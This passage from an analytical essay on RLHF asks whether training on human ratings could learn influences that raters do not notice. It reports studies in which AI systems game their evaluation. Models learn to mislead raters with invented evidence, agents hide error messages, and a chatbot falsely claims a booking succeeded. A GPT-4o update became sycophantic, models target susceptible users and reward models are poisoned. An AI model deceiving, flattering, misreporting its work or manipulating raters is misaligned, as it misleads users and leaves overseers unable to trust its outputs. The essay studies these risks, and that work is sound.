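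$$P(\text{rater picks the changed image}) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \delta\,(w \cdot u)$$

Here $w \cdot u$ measures how well the two patterns agree. It is 1 if they are identical, 0 if they have nothing in common, and −1 if they are opposites.

The algorithm knows nothing about $w$, so it tries random patterns. After each comparison it records $y = 1$ if the rater picked the changed image and $y = -1$ otherwise. After $n$ comparisons it computes the average

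$$g = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i\,u_i$$

Patterns that people picked enter this average as they are, and patterns that people passed over enter with their signs reversed. The random parts gradually cancel, leaving a trace of $w$. The length of this trace is $2\delta/D$, because the average value of $y$ for a given pattern is $2\delta(w \cdot u)$, and the square of $w \cdot u$ averages only $1/D$ for random patterns. The random parts that have not yet cancelled leave an error of length about $1/\sqrt{n}$. The trace is as large as the error when

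$$n = \frac{D^2}{4\delta^2}$$

A larger dimension $D$ makes $w$ harder to learn for two reasons. A random pattern hardly resembles $w$, so each choice carries very little information about it, and there are $D$ separate numbers to estimate.

| Dimensions to search ($D$) | Comparisons if the best pattern wins 52% | Comparisons if it wins 60% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 62,500 | 2,500 |
| 100 | about 6 million | 250,000 |
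| 1,000 | about 600 million | 25 million |
| 150,528 | about 14 trillion | about 570 billion |

The last row is for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, which is small by current standards. Finding a pattern that wins 52% of comparisons would take about 1,700 comparisons from every person on Earth. If all 5 million votes that Ban and colleagues used had been comparisons between versions of one image, the pattern estimated from them would have been practically no better than a random one. By the same formula, 5 million votes are enough to search about 90 dimensions.

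The effect would shrink gradually with fewer comparisons than this. When trace and error are equal, the estimated pattern has a correlation of about 0.7 with the true one, so an image with the estimated pattern added would win about 51.4% of comparisons, instead of the 52% it would win with the true pattern. A hundredth as many comparisons would still give about a tenth of the effect, as long as that is well above what a random pattern would achieve by chance.

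Psychologists already use this calculation on people. In the method of classification images, which *Learning visual biases from human imagination* (2014) reviews, an observer sorts random-noise images into two categories over many trials. The experimenter then adds up the noise images to estimate the observer's mental template. Researchers have used the method to learn about how people process faces, so searching for a pattern through human choices alone is feasible in principle. But the observers are trying to see something in the noise, and a template they actively apply probably shifts their choices much more than a faint pattern would.

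A cleverer search would not avoid the square of $D$. Shamir (2012), in *On the Complexity of Bandit and Derivative-Free Stochastic Convex Optimization*, studied algorithms that can query noisy values of an unknown function but cannot see its gradient. He proved that the number of queries must grow at least with the square of the dimension, even for a well-behaved class of curved functions. Chayti, El Bakkali and Saadi (2026), in *Nonsmooth Nonconvex Optimization from Noisy Comparisons*, proved a similar limit for noisy comparisons in high dimensions, where the noise is large compared with the differences in quality. Their limit holds for every algorithm that relies on comparisons, including one that chooses each new comparison based on earlier answers. Their own method multiplies random changes by the results of comparing them, much like the average above.

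The search takes fewer comparisons if the whole effect sits in one feature that the algorithm can try alone and at full strength. Finding that feature among $D$ candidates is then like finding the best of $D$ slot machines, and Shamir notes that the number of trials this takes grows only in proportion to $D$. Testing 100 features at 4,900 comparisons each takes 490,000 comparisons, while finding a pattern spread across all 100 takes about 6 million.

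### Which way the assumptions err

The model is optimistic in assuming that an image with a tenth of the pattern gets a tenth of the effect. If the pattern instead does nothing below a certain strength, random changes will almost never contain enough of it to affect a choice, and the search will learn nothing. The model also assumes that one pattern works on every image, which seems not to hold for the monkey neurons that Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues steered. If the same is true of people, comparisons of one image will reveal little about which pattern works on the next, unless the generator can learn a rule for tailoring the pattern to each image.

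Visible differences between real outputs dilute the effect further, and raters do not all respond alike. If the pattern works on only half of them, the average effect halves and training needs four times as many ratings to find it.

The model may overestimate how many votes training needs, because a real image generator doesn't vary every colour value independently. Most of the differences between its images come from a much smaller number of properties, such as lighting, texture and colour balance. If a change in a few dozen of these properties sways raters, a large developer already has enough votes to find it. But people can easily see lighting and colour balance, so raters could see a change in them without noticing that it influenced their choices. A change that raters couldn't see would more likely be in fine detail spread over thousands of dimensions, where a search based on human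 choices takes too many votes.

Live feedback raises this limit but doesn't remove it. If a product collected ten million comparisons a day, each as informative as assumed in the model, then after a year training could find a pattern that wins 52% of the time among about 2,400 dimensions, still far short of 150,528.

### What a faint effect is worth to the policy

Finding an effect is only half of the premise, since the policy must also gain enough from it to change. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a feature that wins a share $p$ of comparisons adds $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ to an output's reward. The best policy under a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ then multiplies the odds of producing the feature by

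$$\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

| Share of comparisons won | Added reward | Odds multiplied by, at β = 0.1 | Odds multiplied by, at β = 0.03 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 51% | 0.04 | 1.5 | 3.8 |
| 52% | 0.08 | 2.2 | 14 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 58 | about 740,000 |

A visible improvement can realistically win 60% of comparisons. After Ban and colleagues trained the image generator FLUX.2-dev with their full method, its score on the Arena leaderboard was 69 points higher, which corresponds to beating the original model in about 60% of comparisons. The total gain with human voters was therefore worth about five times as much reward as a single feature that wins 52% of comparisons.

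Larger effects also grow faster. At the start of training, the policy is pushed towards each feature in proportion to the reward it adds, so a feature that adds 0.41 gets about five times the push of an equally common one that adds 0.08. If the developer stops early, the policy will have learned most of the visible advantages and little else.

The best policy can still favor faint features alongside visible ones. If rewards add up, the factors in the table multiply, so the policy raises the odds of the 52% feature by a factor of 2.2 whether or not it has also adopted the 60% feature. Faint effects can also accumulate. If raters' responses do add up in this way, twenty independent features that each win 52% of comparisons would together add 1.6 to the reward, enough to win 83%.

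The multiplication starts from the original model's odds of producing the feature, so odds of one in a million become only 2.2 in a million. Patterns that vary continuously also depend on the original model. Suppose its images vary along some pattern according to a bell curve with standard deviation $s$, and each unit of the pattern adds 0.08 to the reward. The best policy then moves the average image along the pattern by $0.08\,s^2/\beta$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the shift is 0.8 units if $s$ is 1, but only 0.008 units if $s$ is 0.1. A KL penalty therefore protects strongly against patterns that varied very little in the original model's images, which probably include most faint, noise-like ones.

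### The shortcut through a reward model

The search is much easier when a reward model replaces the raters, because a reward model is a network and a computer can calculate its gradient. Shamir points out that the standard limits for algorithms with access to gradients do not depend explicitly on the dimension. An algorithm that would need trillions of human choices to find a pattern can find, in a few steps, one that raises the reward model's score.

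Image generators use this most directly. Many are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until a picture remains. In *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023) calculated how a reward model's score depends on the finished picture, traced this back through the noise-removal steps, and adjusted the generator's parameters to raise the score. With a reward model that scores how attractive images look, this was more than 200 times as fast as a reinforcement learning method, which relies only on the scores of the outputs it tries. The images improved at first, but the generator eventually produced pictures that scored highly and looked very similar to one another.

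This is almost the same calculation that produces adversarial perturbations, with a reward in place of the probability of "cat". Clark and colleagues used their method to train a generator of adversarial examples.

Developers also usually build a reward model on a network that has already learned to recognise objects, textures and styles, so training on the ratings only has to determine how much each of these features matters. The search then runs over features instead of pixels. For a stimulus that raters don't notice, this helps only if the reward model responds to the same thing as their eyes, which could happen in two ways.

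The reward model might learn the response from the ratings, but then the sample-size problem returns, though with fewer dimensions, and ordinary training choices can make it worse. For example, Ban and colleagues randomly varied the colours and added noise to every pixel while training their reward model, so that it would not depend on low-level image statistics. This would tend to obscure a faint pattern even if that pattern had influenced the voters.

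The other possibility is transfer, in which an influence found using a model also works on people, so human ratings don't need to reveal the effect. Veerabadran and colleagues found that perturbations computed against ordinary classifiers shift people's choices slightly in the same direction. Perturbations computed against a reward model might likewise make a picture slightly more appealing to people, though nobody appears to have tested this. Transfer is the most plausible way for training to find an unnoticed stimulus in images, because the extensive search runs on a network instead of relying on human ratings.

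### Most exploits fool only the reward model

So far, the exploits that researchers have found in image training raise the reward model's score but make the pictures worse. Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, describe this as an adversarial attack on the reward model, in which small changes to an image greatly increase the reward without improving quality. They measured how much the worst small change to an image would lower the reward model's score. As this drop grew during training, two other preference models rated the images lower, with correlations of −0.80 and −0.67. Kim and Sim used those two models in place of people, so this is indirect evidence about human preferences.

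Training can also exploit a reward model without gradients. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained an image generator by reinforcement learning against several reward models. With each one, the generator produced pictures with obvious faults, such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs, and a human body merged with a bear's head. They then tested the reward models on 202 pairs of images, each with one faulty image and one clean one. A widely used model of human preference scored the clean image higher in just 53% of pairs, and two other quality scores were higher for the faulty image in more than half.

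When Ban and colleagues trained FLUX.2-dev against a preference reward alone, the reward kept rising while quality levelled off and then fell. Even after they added rewards for following the prompt, the generator sometimes inserted garbled text that nobody had asked for, or produced something like a photograph when asked for a storybook style. Weakening the penalty on change has a similar effect. In *ROCM* (2025), another study of image generators, people's actual preference rose at first as the penalty's weight, β, was lowered, then declined. According to *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (2025), using reward gradients directly without such over-optimisation is an open problem.

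All of these exploits are visible, but that is little evidence against invisible ones, because researchers recognise an exploit when the reward rises and people or other measures disagree. They would count a pattern that raised the reward and also swayed people as an improvement. Most of the 60% win rate on Arena surely reflects better pictures, but researchers cannot tell from a vote count whether a picture won because it was better or because it swayed voters.

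A deliberate attack can make reward models respond strongly to image changes that people mostly overlook. In *The Alignment Illusion*, Duan, Yao and colleagues (2025) describe BadReward, an attack that makes barely visible changes to a small share of the images used to train reward models. The attacked models favoured images with a feature the researchers had chosen, such as a bald head on a chief executive, in 88–100% of test pairs. Three annotators checked 120 of the altered images. By their combined verdict, only one (0.83%) was abnormal, though individual annotators flagged up to 7.5%. Duan and colleagues call this human study small, and people told to search for perturbations have done far better in some other experiments.

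The annotators rated honestly, preferring the altered images to deliberately worse ones for their visible quality, and there is no sign that the hidden changes influenced them. BadReward is therefore an attack on the reward model, not evidence that an image can imperceptibly sway a person. It shows that careful raters cannot control how a reward model responds to details they cannot see. A deliberate attacker also designed the changes, and ordinary training has none.

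The attack largely failed when Duan and colleagues tried to make a generator draw cats in a flat anime style. The generator had drawn none in 256 attempts before the attack, and after reinforcement learning against the corrupted reward model it drew them only about 2% of the time. They suggest that the generator rarely produced anything that would have earned the extra reward, so training had little to reinforce.

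### Whether fresh ratings remove the exploits

Suppose a reward model overrates a feature, scoring it as if it won 60% of comparisons, and the developer then asks people to rate the policy's latest outputs. If raters are indifferent to the feature, their new choices split evenly, the extra reward shrinks towards zero, and the KL penalty pulls the policy back. If they dislike the feature, its reward becomes negative. But if the feature sways them enough to win 52% of comparisons, the extra reward shrinks only to 0.08, and the policy keeps some of the feature.

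Repeating this over many rounds removes the exploits that fool only the reward model and leaves those that also sway people. Telling a 52% win rate from a 60% one takes only about 300 comparisons, so fresh ratings quickly correct a large mistake by the reward model. Telling 52% from 50% takes thousands, and until then a faint influence is hard to tell from a harmless quirk.

The filter also offers a way to avoid searching pixel by pixel, which would take an enormous number of comparisons. The reward model's gradients supply candidate patterns, and the raters' choices determine which ones remain. If one candidate in a hundred swayed people enough to win 52% of the time, testing all hundred would take about 490,000 comparisons, well within the 5 million votes behind Ban and colleagues' reward model. The real fraction could be much smaller, or zero. Nobody runs these tests deliberately, but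 new comparisons have a similar effect whenever some outputs contain a candidate pattern and others don't.

In the best experiment on repeated feedback, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) put a small language model through four rounds of fresh preferences, reward-model training and policy training. Exploitation of the reward model tended to fall from round to round, most of all when they kept the preferences from every earlier round. For most methods the gains faded after the third round, and some exploitation remained after the fourth. A larger reward model simulated the raters, and its scores also served as the measure of true quality, so any trick that raised those scores would have counted as a genuine improvement. The experiment supports the claim that fresh feedback corrects errors in a reward model, but it could not reveal errors in the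 raters, so it cannot settle whether training could find an influence that raters cannot notice.

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research non-profit FAR.AI, accepts that such correction by people helps but warns that a system may exploit the reward model faster than people can correct it, or may learn to trick them. The essay also suggests that people may be vulnerable to adversarial examples too, but that these are harder to find because experiments on people are expensive and nobody can inspect the workings of a brain as they can a network's.

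In the discussion of the essay, one critic replied that repeated feedback makes the problem manageable. The reward model only has to be mostly right about the outputs the current policy produces, not about every possible output, and each batch of ratings lets the policy move a little further. On this view, a weak reward model means the developer needs more ratings. The critic saw RLHF working well commercially and needing fewer ratings as models grew more capable, and expected both trends to continue.

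A defender of the essay agreed with much of this. If the corrections never caught up, the policy would move from one exploit to the next and be useless but probably not very dangerous. The defender was less confident about the number of ratings needed, which might grow exponentially if people had to correct most exploits one by one, and thought that teaching a model superhuman abilities would take much more training than bringing out abilities it already has. The defender also proposed a slower procedure, in which the developer trains the policy against the current reward model, has people rate the results, then resets the policy to its earlier state and retrains it with the corrected reward model. The policy then never keeps what it gained from an exploit that the raters caught.

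The critic has the stronger argument about exploits that fool only the reward model, because these are conspicuous and make the product worse, so developers have strong commercial reasons to fix them. Neither side's argument covers exploits that sway people. The critic said outright that RLHF needs people who can withstand the AI's influence, but treated that as a separate problem. Returning the policy to an earlier state wouldn't help, because the raters would approve the exploit each time it reappeared.

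### What is different about text

Raters can read every word of an ordinary answer, so text leaves almost no room for an unnoticed stimulus. But they may still not notice how the words influence them.

Training also can't adjust a language model's output by following the reward model's gradient directly, because the model chooses from a fixed list of words and word fragments. An image generator can make a pixel 1% brighter, but no word is 1% of the way from "probably" to "certainly". Developers therefore usually train language models by reinforcement learning, as Wolf and colleagues did. The policy can still learn to exploit the reward model, but it has to happen to write each trick before training can reinforce it.

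However, the search may cover far fewer dimensions. Competent answers differ largely in a limited number of stylistic choices, such as tone, order, formatting, the number of examples and how often the writer hedges. With ten such choices, the formula gives 62,500 comparisons for finding a combination that wins 52% of the time, which is an ordinary amount of data for a developer. With a hundred, it gives about 6 million, which is close to what Ban and colleagues had for images. A language model also varies its style from answer to answer, so training has plenty of examples of each choice to reinforce. An unnoticed influence is therefore much easier to find in text than in pixels.

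A model's answers can also contain a pattern that isn't visible in any single answer. Suppose training leads a model to open 12% of its answers with a reassuring phrase, up from 8%. A rater who reads one answer may see the phrase but can't see that it has become more frequent. Anyone comparing the two versions of the model would need almost 900 answers from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A developer can easily collect that many answers but has to know which phrase to count.

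Training is much less likely to find Christiano's hypothetical "magic phrase" that makes an evaluator fail. Suppose the original model would write such a phrase once in a trillion answers. With β at 0.1, the phrase would have to win about 94% of comparisons before the best policy used it in half of its answers. Training would also have to come across the phrase, and a run that samples a few million answers would almost certainly never produce it.

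## What training on ratings has been seen to exploit

The fourth premise is that training would reinforce an imperceptible influence even though there are easier, visible ways to get a high rating. In the cases researchers and developers have documented, training exploited features that raters could see or errors they could have found.

### Errors that raters miss

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, ran the best-known experiment on undetected errors. They trained small language models on two tasks. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a puzzle. People judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which was which. Thirty-five experienced readers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes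 to judge each answer. Ten students who could program had ten minutes to judge each program, and could write and run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on human judgments of similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from two chatbots. They had too few human ratings of code to train a reward model. Their raters mostly wrote a few simple tests, so the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests. The code experiment therefore imitated human ratings without using any in training.

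| Task and reward | Change in approval of all answers | Wrong answers approved, before training | Wrong answers approved, after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Code, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, raters' approval of wrong answers rose by 24.1, 23.5 and 18.3 percentage points, a relative increase of 50–62%. These rates cover only questions the model got wrong both before and after training. The models' overall accuracy barely improved.

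The raters kept up their effort. They used the full three minutes on answers from both versions, and spent slightly longer on programs written after training than on those written before. The model trained on the reading task invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less often. In one coding example, the trained model's program passed every test the raters wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The original model's program passed 58.3% of the full set and had an error that was easier to find.

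Raters missed these errors but could have found them with more time. They sometimes knew what had influenced them. One rater cited an invented statistic as a reason for agreeing with an answer, not knowing it was false.

### The dispute over the experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* that major bugs may explain much of this result. In the reading task, the reward models never received the passage, so they couldn't check an answer and could only reward arguments that sounded good. The model being trained received only the opening of each passage. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o check these openings, and it judged that about 88% lacked the information needed to answer the question. When they repeated the training, the model learned to choose the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

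They reran the version that used Chatbot Arena votes. With the original settings, the reward again rose while accuracy slipped. They then gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer language model that could take in that much text, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy then rose with the reward, from about 49% to 72%. When they removed the same text again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose. The original result therefore also depended on the older model or its prompts.

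Wen and colleagues replied that they had withheld the passage on purpose. They wanted a reward model with the same limitation as people, who can't check a long article in a few minutes. They added that they had never told the model to deceive anyone or directly rewarded it for doing so.

The corrected experiment shows that training can improve accuracy when the reward model has enough information to recognise a correct answer and the policy has enough to find one. This is good evidence against treating the original numbers as typical of RLHF. It is weaker evidence about tasks where raters can't tell right from wrong, which is where undetected errors matter most. Chandna and colleagues also didn't repeat the human study, which would be needed to tell whether a model that is right 72% of the time had still become more convincing when it is wrong.

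Chandna and colleagues did not rerun the code experiment either. Its software had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but they would be somewhat surprised if such faults explained most of the effect. However, the effect was measured in only ten raters, and the rise in their error rates was barely significant (p = 0.049). Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people.

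### When raters see only part of what happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) proved in *When Your AIs Deceive You* that this incentive can arise without any bug. They consider an AI agent whose rater sees only part of its work, such as a log file. The rater infers what probably happened and prefers the log that suggests the better outcome.

Let $J(\pi)$ be the true average value of what a policy $\pi$ does, and $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)$ the average value that it appears to have, given what the rater sees and believes. With unlimited comparisons, standard RLHF favours the policy with the highest $J_{\text{obs}}$. The two quantities differ by

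$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) - J(\pi) = E^{+}(\pi) - E^{-}(\pi)$$

where $E^{+}$ is the average amount by which the rater overestimates outcomes and $E^{-}$ is the average amount by which the rater underestimates them. Now compare the policy that looks best with the policy that is best. The one that looks best has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ and a lower $J$, so its difference on the left is larger. It follows that the rater must overestimate it more, underestimate it less, or both.

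Lang and colleagues call the first possibility deceptive inflation and the second overjustification, in which the agent sacrifices real value to make its good work visible, for instance by producing long logs that nobody wants. The theorem assumes that a given situation always produces the same observation, and that the policy that looks best is not actually the best.

One of their examples is an agent that installs software and can suppress error messages. To illustrate the incentive with invented numbers, suppose the installation succeeds half the time. A success is worth 6, a failure with an error message is worth −4, and a failure without one is worth −6 because the user doesn't know what to fix. An agent that reports errors then averages 1, while one that hides them averages 0.

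However, an empty log might also mean that the agent never tried to install the software, which is worth 0. If the rater thinks there is a 10% chance that an empty log conceals a failure, the rater values the log at −0.6, and the agent that hides errors appears to average 2.7. Training then favours hiding errors, unless the rater puts the chance of a concealed failure above two thirds. In simulations of their own version of this example, Lang and colleagues found that the agent's behaviour switched exactly where they had predicted from their theory.

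The rater in this argument reads the log correctly and reasons sensibly, so deceptive inflation requires only undetected errors, not a quirk of perception. If raters knew exactly how the policy behaves and reasoned perfectly, $J_{\text{obs}}$ would equal $J$ and the problem would disappear, but real raters don't have this knowledge. The theorem gives only the direction of the error, which could be large or tiny in practice.

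### Attractive faces

Image generators provide the most complete example of a bias that passes from raters to reward models and then to the trained model. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) asked 47 people to rank sets of four faces. Participants were told that all the faces were AI-generated, but half were real photographs. Some participants ranked the faces by image fidelity or quality, and others by aesthetic preference. Afterwards, the participants rated how attractive each face was, from 0 to 100.

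People tended to rank real photographs higher when they found them more attractive, even though the photographs should have been about equally realistic. They did this under both instructions, but less strongly when asked about fidelity.

To see how this could affect a leaderboard, the researchers used the rankings to simulate 10,000 contests. When they matched attractive AI-generated faces against less attractive real ones, the AI faces finished 124 Elo points ahead, which corresponds to winning about 67% of comparisons. Attractive real faces led less attractive AI ones by only 12 points, but the difference in attractiveness was also smaller, about 10 points on the 100-point scale instead of 34.

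The 124-point lead may overstate the effect of attractiveness. The researchers chose the faces using ratings that the same participants gave after ranking them, and ranking a face first may lead a person to rate it as more attractive.

Their tests of reward models avoid this problem. They altered 100 photographs along 40 attributes, such as pale skin and narrow eyes, and scored the 16,000 resulting images with five reward models trained on human preferences. In four of them, attractiveness correlated with the score more strongly than any other attribute did, at 0.49 to 0.68. In the fifth, whose raters' instructions put less emphasis on personal taste, the correlation was 0.30. Attractiveness was not among the five strongest attributes in either of two comparison models not trained on human preferences. On real, unaltered photographs, the one preference model that had also trained on real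 images still showed a correlation of 0.35.

Mannering and colleagues trained two generators to score higher on these reward models, one of them with the gradient method that Clark and colleagues had developed, and the generated faces became more attractive, younger and more feminine. They also asked an existing generator for "a photo of an unattractive face" and adjusted its starting noise in 20 steps to raise a reward model's score. The score rose, but the faces became attractive, the opposite of what the prompt asked for. Another network's estimate of their average attractiveness rose from 0.15 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1.

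Raters can plainly see attractiveness, but they can fail to notice its influence on them. People who ranked faces by aesthetic preference may have favoured attractive ones deliberately, which would be a reasonable way to answer the question. The influence more likely went unnoticed among people who were asked about fidelity. Rankings alone can't confirm this, because they don't show what the raters thought they were judging.

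### Length, formatting and tone

Similar biases affect text. Wen and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people approved flawed answers that were long, assertive or flattering. In another study they cite, researchers trained a model against a reward model that had learned from upvotes on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. The trained model learned to write longer answers of lower quality. Length and formatting also affect how people vote on Chatbot Arena, so in 2024 it began to offer rankings that adjust for answer length and for the use of headings, bold type and lists.

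An authoritative explanation can persuade people without sounding forceful. *When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) reports an experiment in which more than 200 people saw an AI system's answers with explanations, some designed to make wrong answers convincing. People trusted these wrong answers almost as much as correct ones. The most effective explanations combined a neutral tone, citations or statistics, and the reasoning style of an expert in the subject. Most participants based their trust on the explanation, not on the underlying facts. The explanations were not trained on ratings, so the experiment shows only what such training could exploit.

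There is much more evidence that length and tone affect raters' judgments than there is about whether raters notice, so it is unclear how often they don't.

### Flattery and live users

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, much more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished the rollout on 25 April, recognised the problem within two days and began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

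The update added a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. These were early assessments, not controlled experiments, so it is unclear how much of the sycophancy came from the clicks.

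Before the release, OpenAI's automated evaluations had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy in its release process. It released the model because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

Users who believed the praise may have been swayed by the flattery without noticing. Others probably recognised it and clicked thumbs-up anyway. It was still visible enough that it made testers uneasy and OpenAI identified it within days. An invisible influence might have produced equally good test results and given testers no reason to object.

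Live feedback also lets a model learn which users are easiest to sway. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied this in simulations where language models played the users and gave thumbs-up or thumbs-down feedback. In therapy-style conversations, some simulated users approved of answers that encouraged harmful habits, such as drug use. Even when only 2% of users did so, the trained model learned to recognise them from details in their backgrounds. It encouraged their habits and behaved appropriately with nearly everyone else.

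Targeting of this kind could make weak influences much easier to find. If an influence works on only 2% of raters, its average effect is 50 times smaller than if it worked on all of them, so finding it in pooled ratings takes about 2,500 times as many ratings. If the model can distinguish susceptible users, it can learn from their ratings separately and needs only about 50 times as many in total. This is less of a concern with contractors, because the model usually has no information about who will rate its answer.

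Some safeguards made the behaviour subtler. In one scenario, a chatbot failed to make a booking, but the user couldn't see this. The chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded, which is an undetected error. When Williams and colleagues used another AI model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data, the chatbot stopped lying but learned to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in that weather. This is closer to an unnoticed influence, because a user can read the remark without realising how it affects their rating.

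Filtering did reduce harmful behaviour in several of the other tests. Mixing in standard safety data did little to make the models less harmful, even when it made up 75% of the training data, though it improved their scores on safety benchmarks. Common tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little change even in the most harmful models.

The researchers wrote the users' weaknesses into the simulation, so it can't show how many real people would respond this way. The booking example supports part of the fourth premise, because training produced a subtler trick when the filter blocked an obvious one, though the subtler trick was still a sentence anyone could read.

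### Models trained to persuade

Training on ratings rewards influence only as a side effect. Some researchers have instead selected directly for influence, which gives a better idea of the methods that work best.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with a total of 76,977 people in the UK. They trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each reply would change a person's political opinion. The chatbot then drafted at least 12 replies at every turn and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This increased the average opinion change by 2.32 points on a 100-point scale in two open models, but by only 0.63 points in models that developers had already tuned extensively.

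Replies packed with factual claims persuaded people most. The methods that made the chatbots more persuasive also made their claims less accurate, so some of the influence probably came from undetected errors. But the number of claims may explain only a small part of the 2.32-point gain from the reward model. Selecting replies added 1.15 claims to an average conversation with the open models. Across the prompting strategies the researchers tried, each extra claim went with 0.30 points more persuasion. At that rate, the added claims would account for about 0.35 points of the gain. The rest may have come simply from claims that were more relevant or better expressed.

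Picking the best of 12 replies is also weak optimisation, because it can make a given reply at most 12 times as likely as before. Ziegler and colleagues allowed training to make a typical output about 22,000 times as likely.

Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, got a different result when 835 people read texts on ten political questions. The researchers first trained a small model on conspiracy websites so that it would stop refusing requests to persuade. Further training on persuasive arguments increased its effect on readers' opinions by 0.30 standard deviations. Training it next on pairs of arguments in which one had changed people's opinions more than the other added only 0.03.

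However, with about 167 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of roughly 0.3 standard deviations or more. The researchers also chose their training settings by checking the model's output for coherence, not persuasiveness. Their result is therefore weak evidence against the gain Hackenburg and colleagues found.

*Visual Persuasion* (Cherep et al., 2026) tested something similar with pictures of products, houses, hotels and job candidates. An image editor altered each picture over many rounds, guided by the choices and comments of an AI judge. Sixty-four people then made 1,920 choices between the original pictures, versions edited once, and the final versions. They chose the originals about 30% of the time and the final versions 62–68% of the time, depending on the search method.

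Most of this improvement came from the first edit, when the researchers simply asked for a more appealing picture. People chose those versions 56–62% of the time. Only one of the three search methods clearly improved on the first edit in later rounds.

The researchers also compared the final pictures from the three methods with one another. AI judges chose one method's pictures 54–77% of the time and another's only 13–31%, while fifty people chose all three about equally often. Much of what the search gained beyond simple improvements therefore seems to have been specific to AI judges. This suggests that what sways an AI judge won't always sway people, though it doesn't rule out a small effect on them.

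The edits, which included warmer lighting, tidier gardens and business suits, were easy to see. They may have influenced people who thought they were judging only the product or the candidate, without those people realizing it. The search did not use human ratings.

### The missing case

No published case appears to show training on ratings producing an unnoticed stimulus. The documented cases fall into the other two categories or involve an influence that people recognised.

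| What raised the rating or changed the opinion | Who judged | Kind of influence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Convincing wrong answers (Wen and colleagues) | people | undetected errors, in a disputed experiment |
| Hidden error messages (Lang and colleagues) | simulated raters | undetected errors |
| Attractive faces (Mannering and colleagues) | people and reward models | probably an unnoticed influence for some raters |
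| Flattery and agreement (OpenAI) | live users | unnoticed by some, probably recognised by others |
| False claims of a booking, then discouragement (Williams and colleagues) | simulated users | undetected errors, then something closer to an unnoticed influence |
| Many factual claims, some of them false (Hackenburg and colleagues) | people | undetected errors, perhaps with unnoticed influences |

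One possible reason is that visible ways of swaying raters earn more reward. If attractive faces really win 67% of comparisons, attractiveness is worth about nine times as much reward as a feature that wins 52%. Concealment can also make persuasion less effective. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), a chatbot promoted certain products, and telling it to hide its persuasive intent cut its success rate by 20.5 percentage points, to 40.7%. But that model was following an instruction, and training might have taught it to hide its intent more effectively.

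Existing studies may also have too little statistical power to find small effects. Even if all 1,920 choices in the study by Cherep and colleagues had tested a single feature, they could have reliably revealed a preference of about 53%, but not one of 52%. Another limitation is that Mannering and colleagues tested 40 facial attributes that someone had already named, which would not include a faint pattern that nobody has described.

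Both explanations are probably partly true. The lack of a known case is fairly reassuring for text, which leaves little room for an unnoticed stimulus. It is much less so for images, because the human studies described here would have missed a pattern that wins 52% of comparisons.

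## Limiting what reaches raters and how hard it is optimised

The fifth premise is that ordinary safeguards would leave an imperceptible influence in place. Developers can alter outputs before raters see them, change how raters judge, or limit how strongly training optimises the reward. Researchers designed most of these methods to correct networks' mistakes and have tested few of them on human raters.

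### Altering what raters see

If a developer recompresses, resizes or crops every image before raters see it, a faint pattern may not survive, in which case their ratings would not reinforce it. The evidence that this could work comes from image classifiers.

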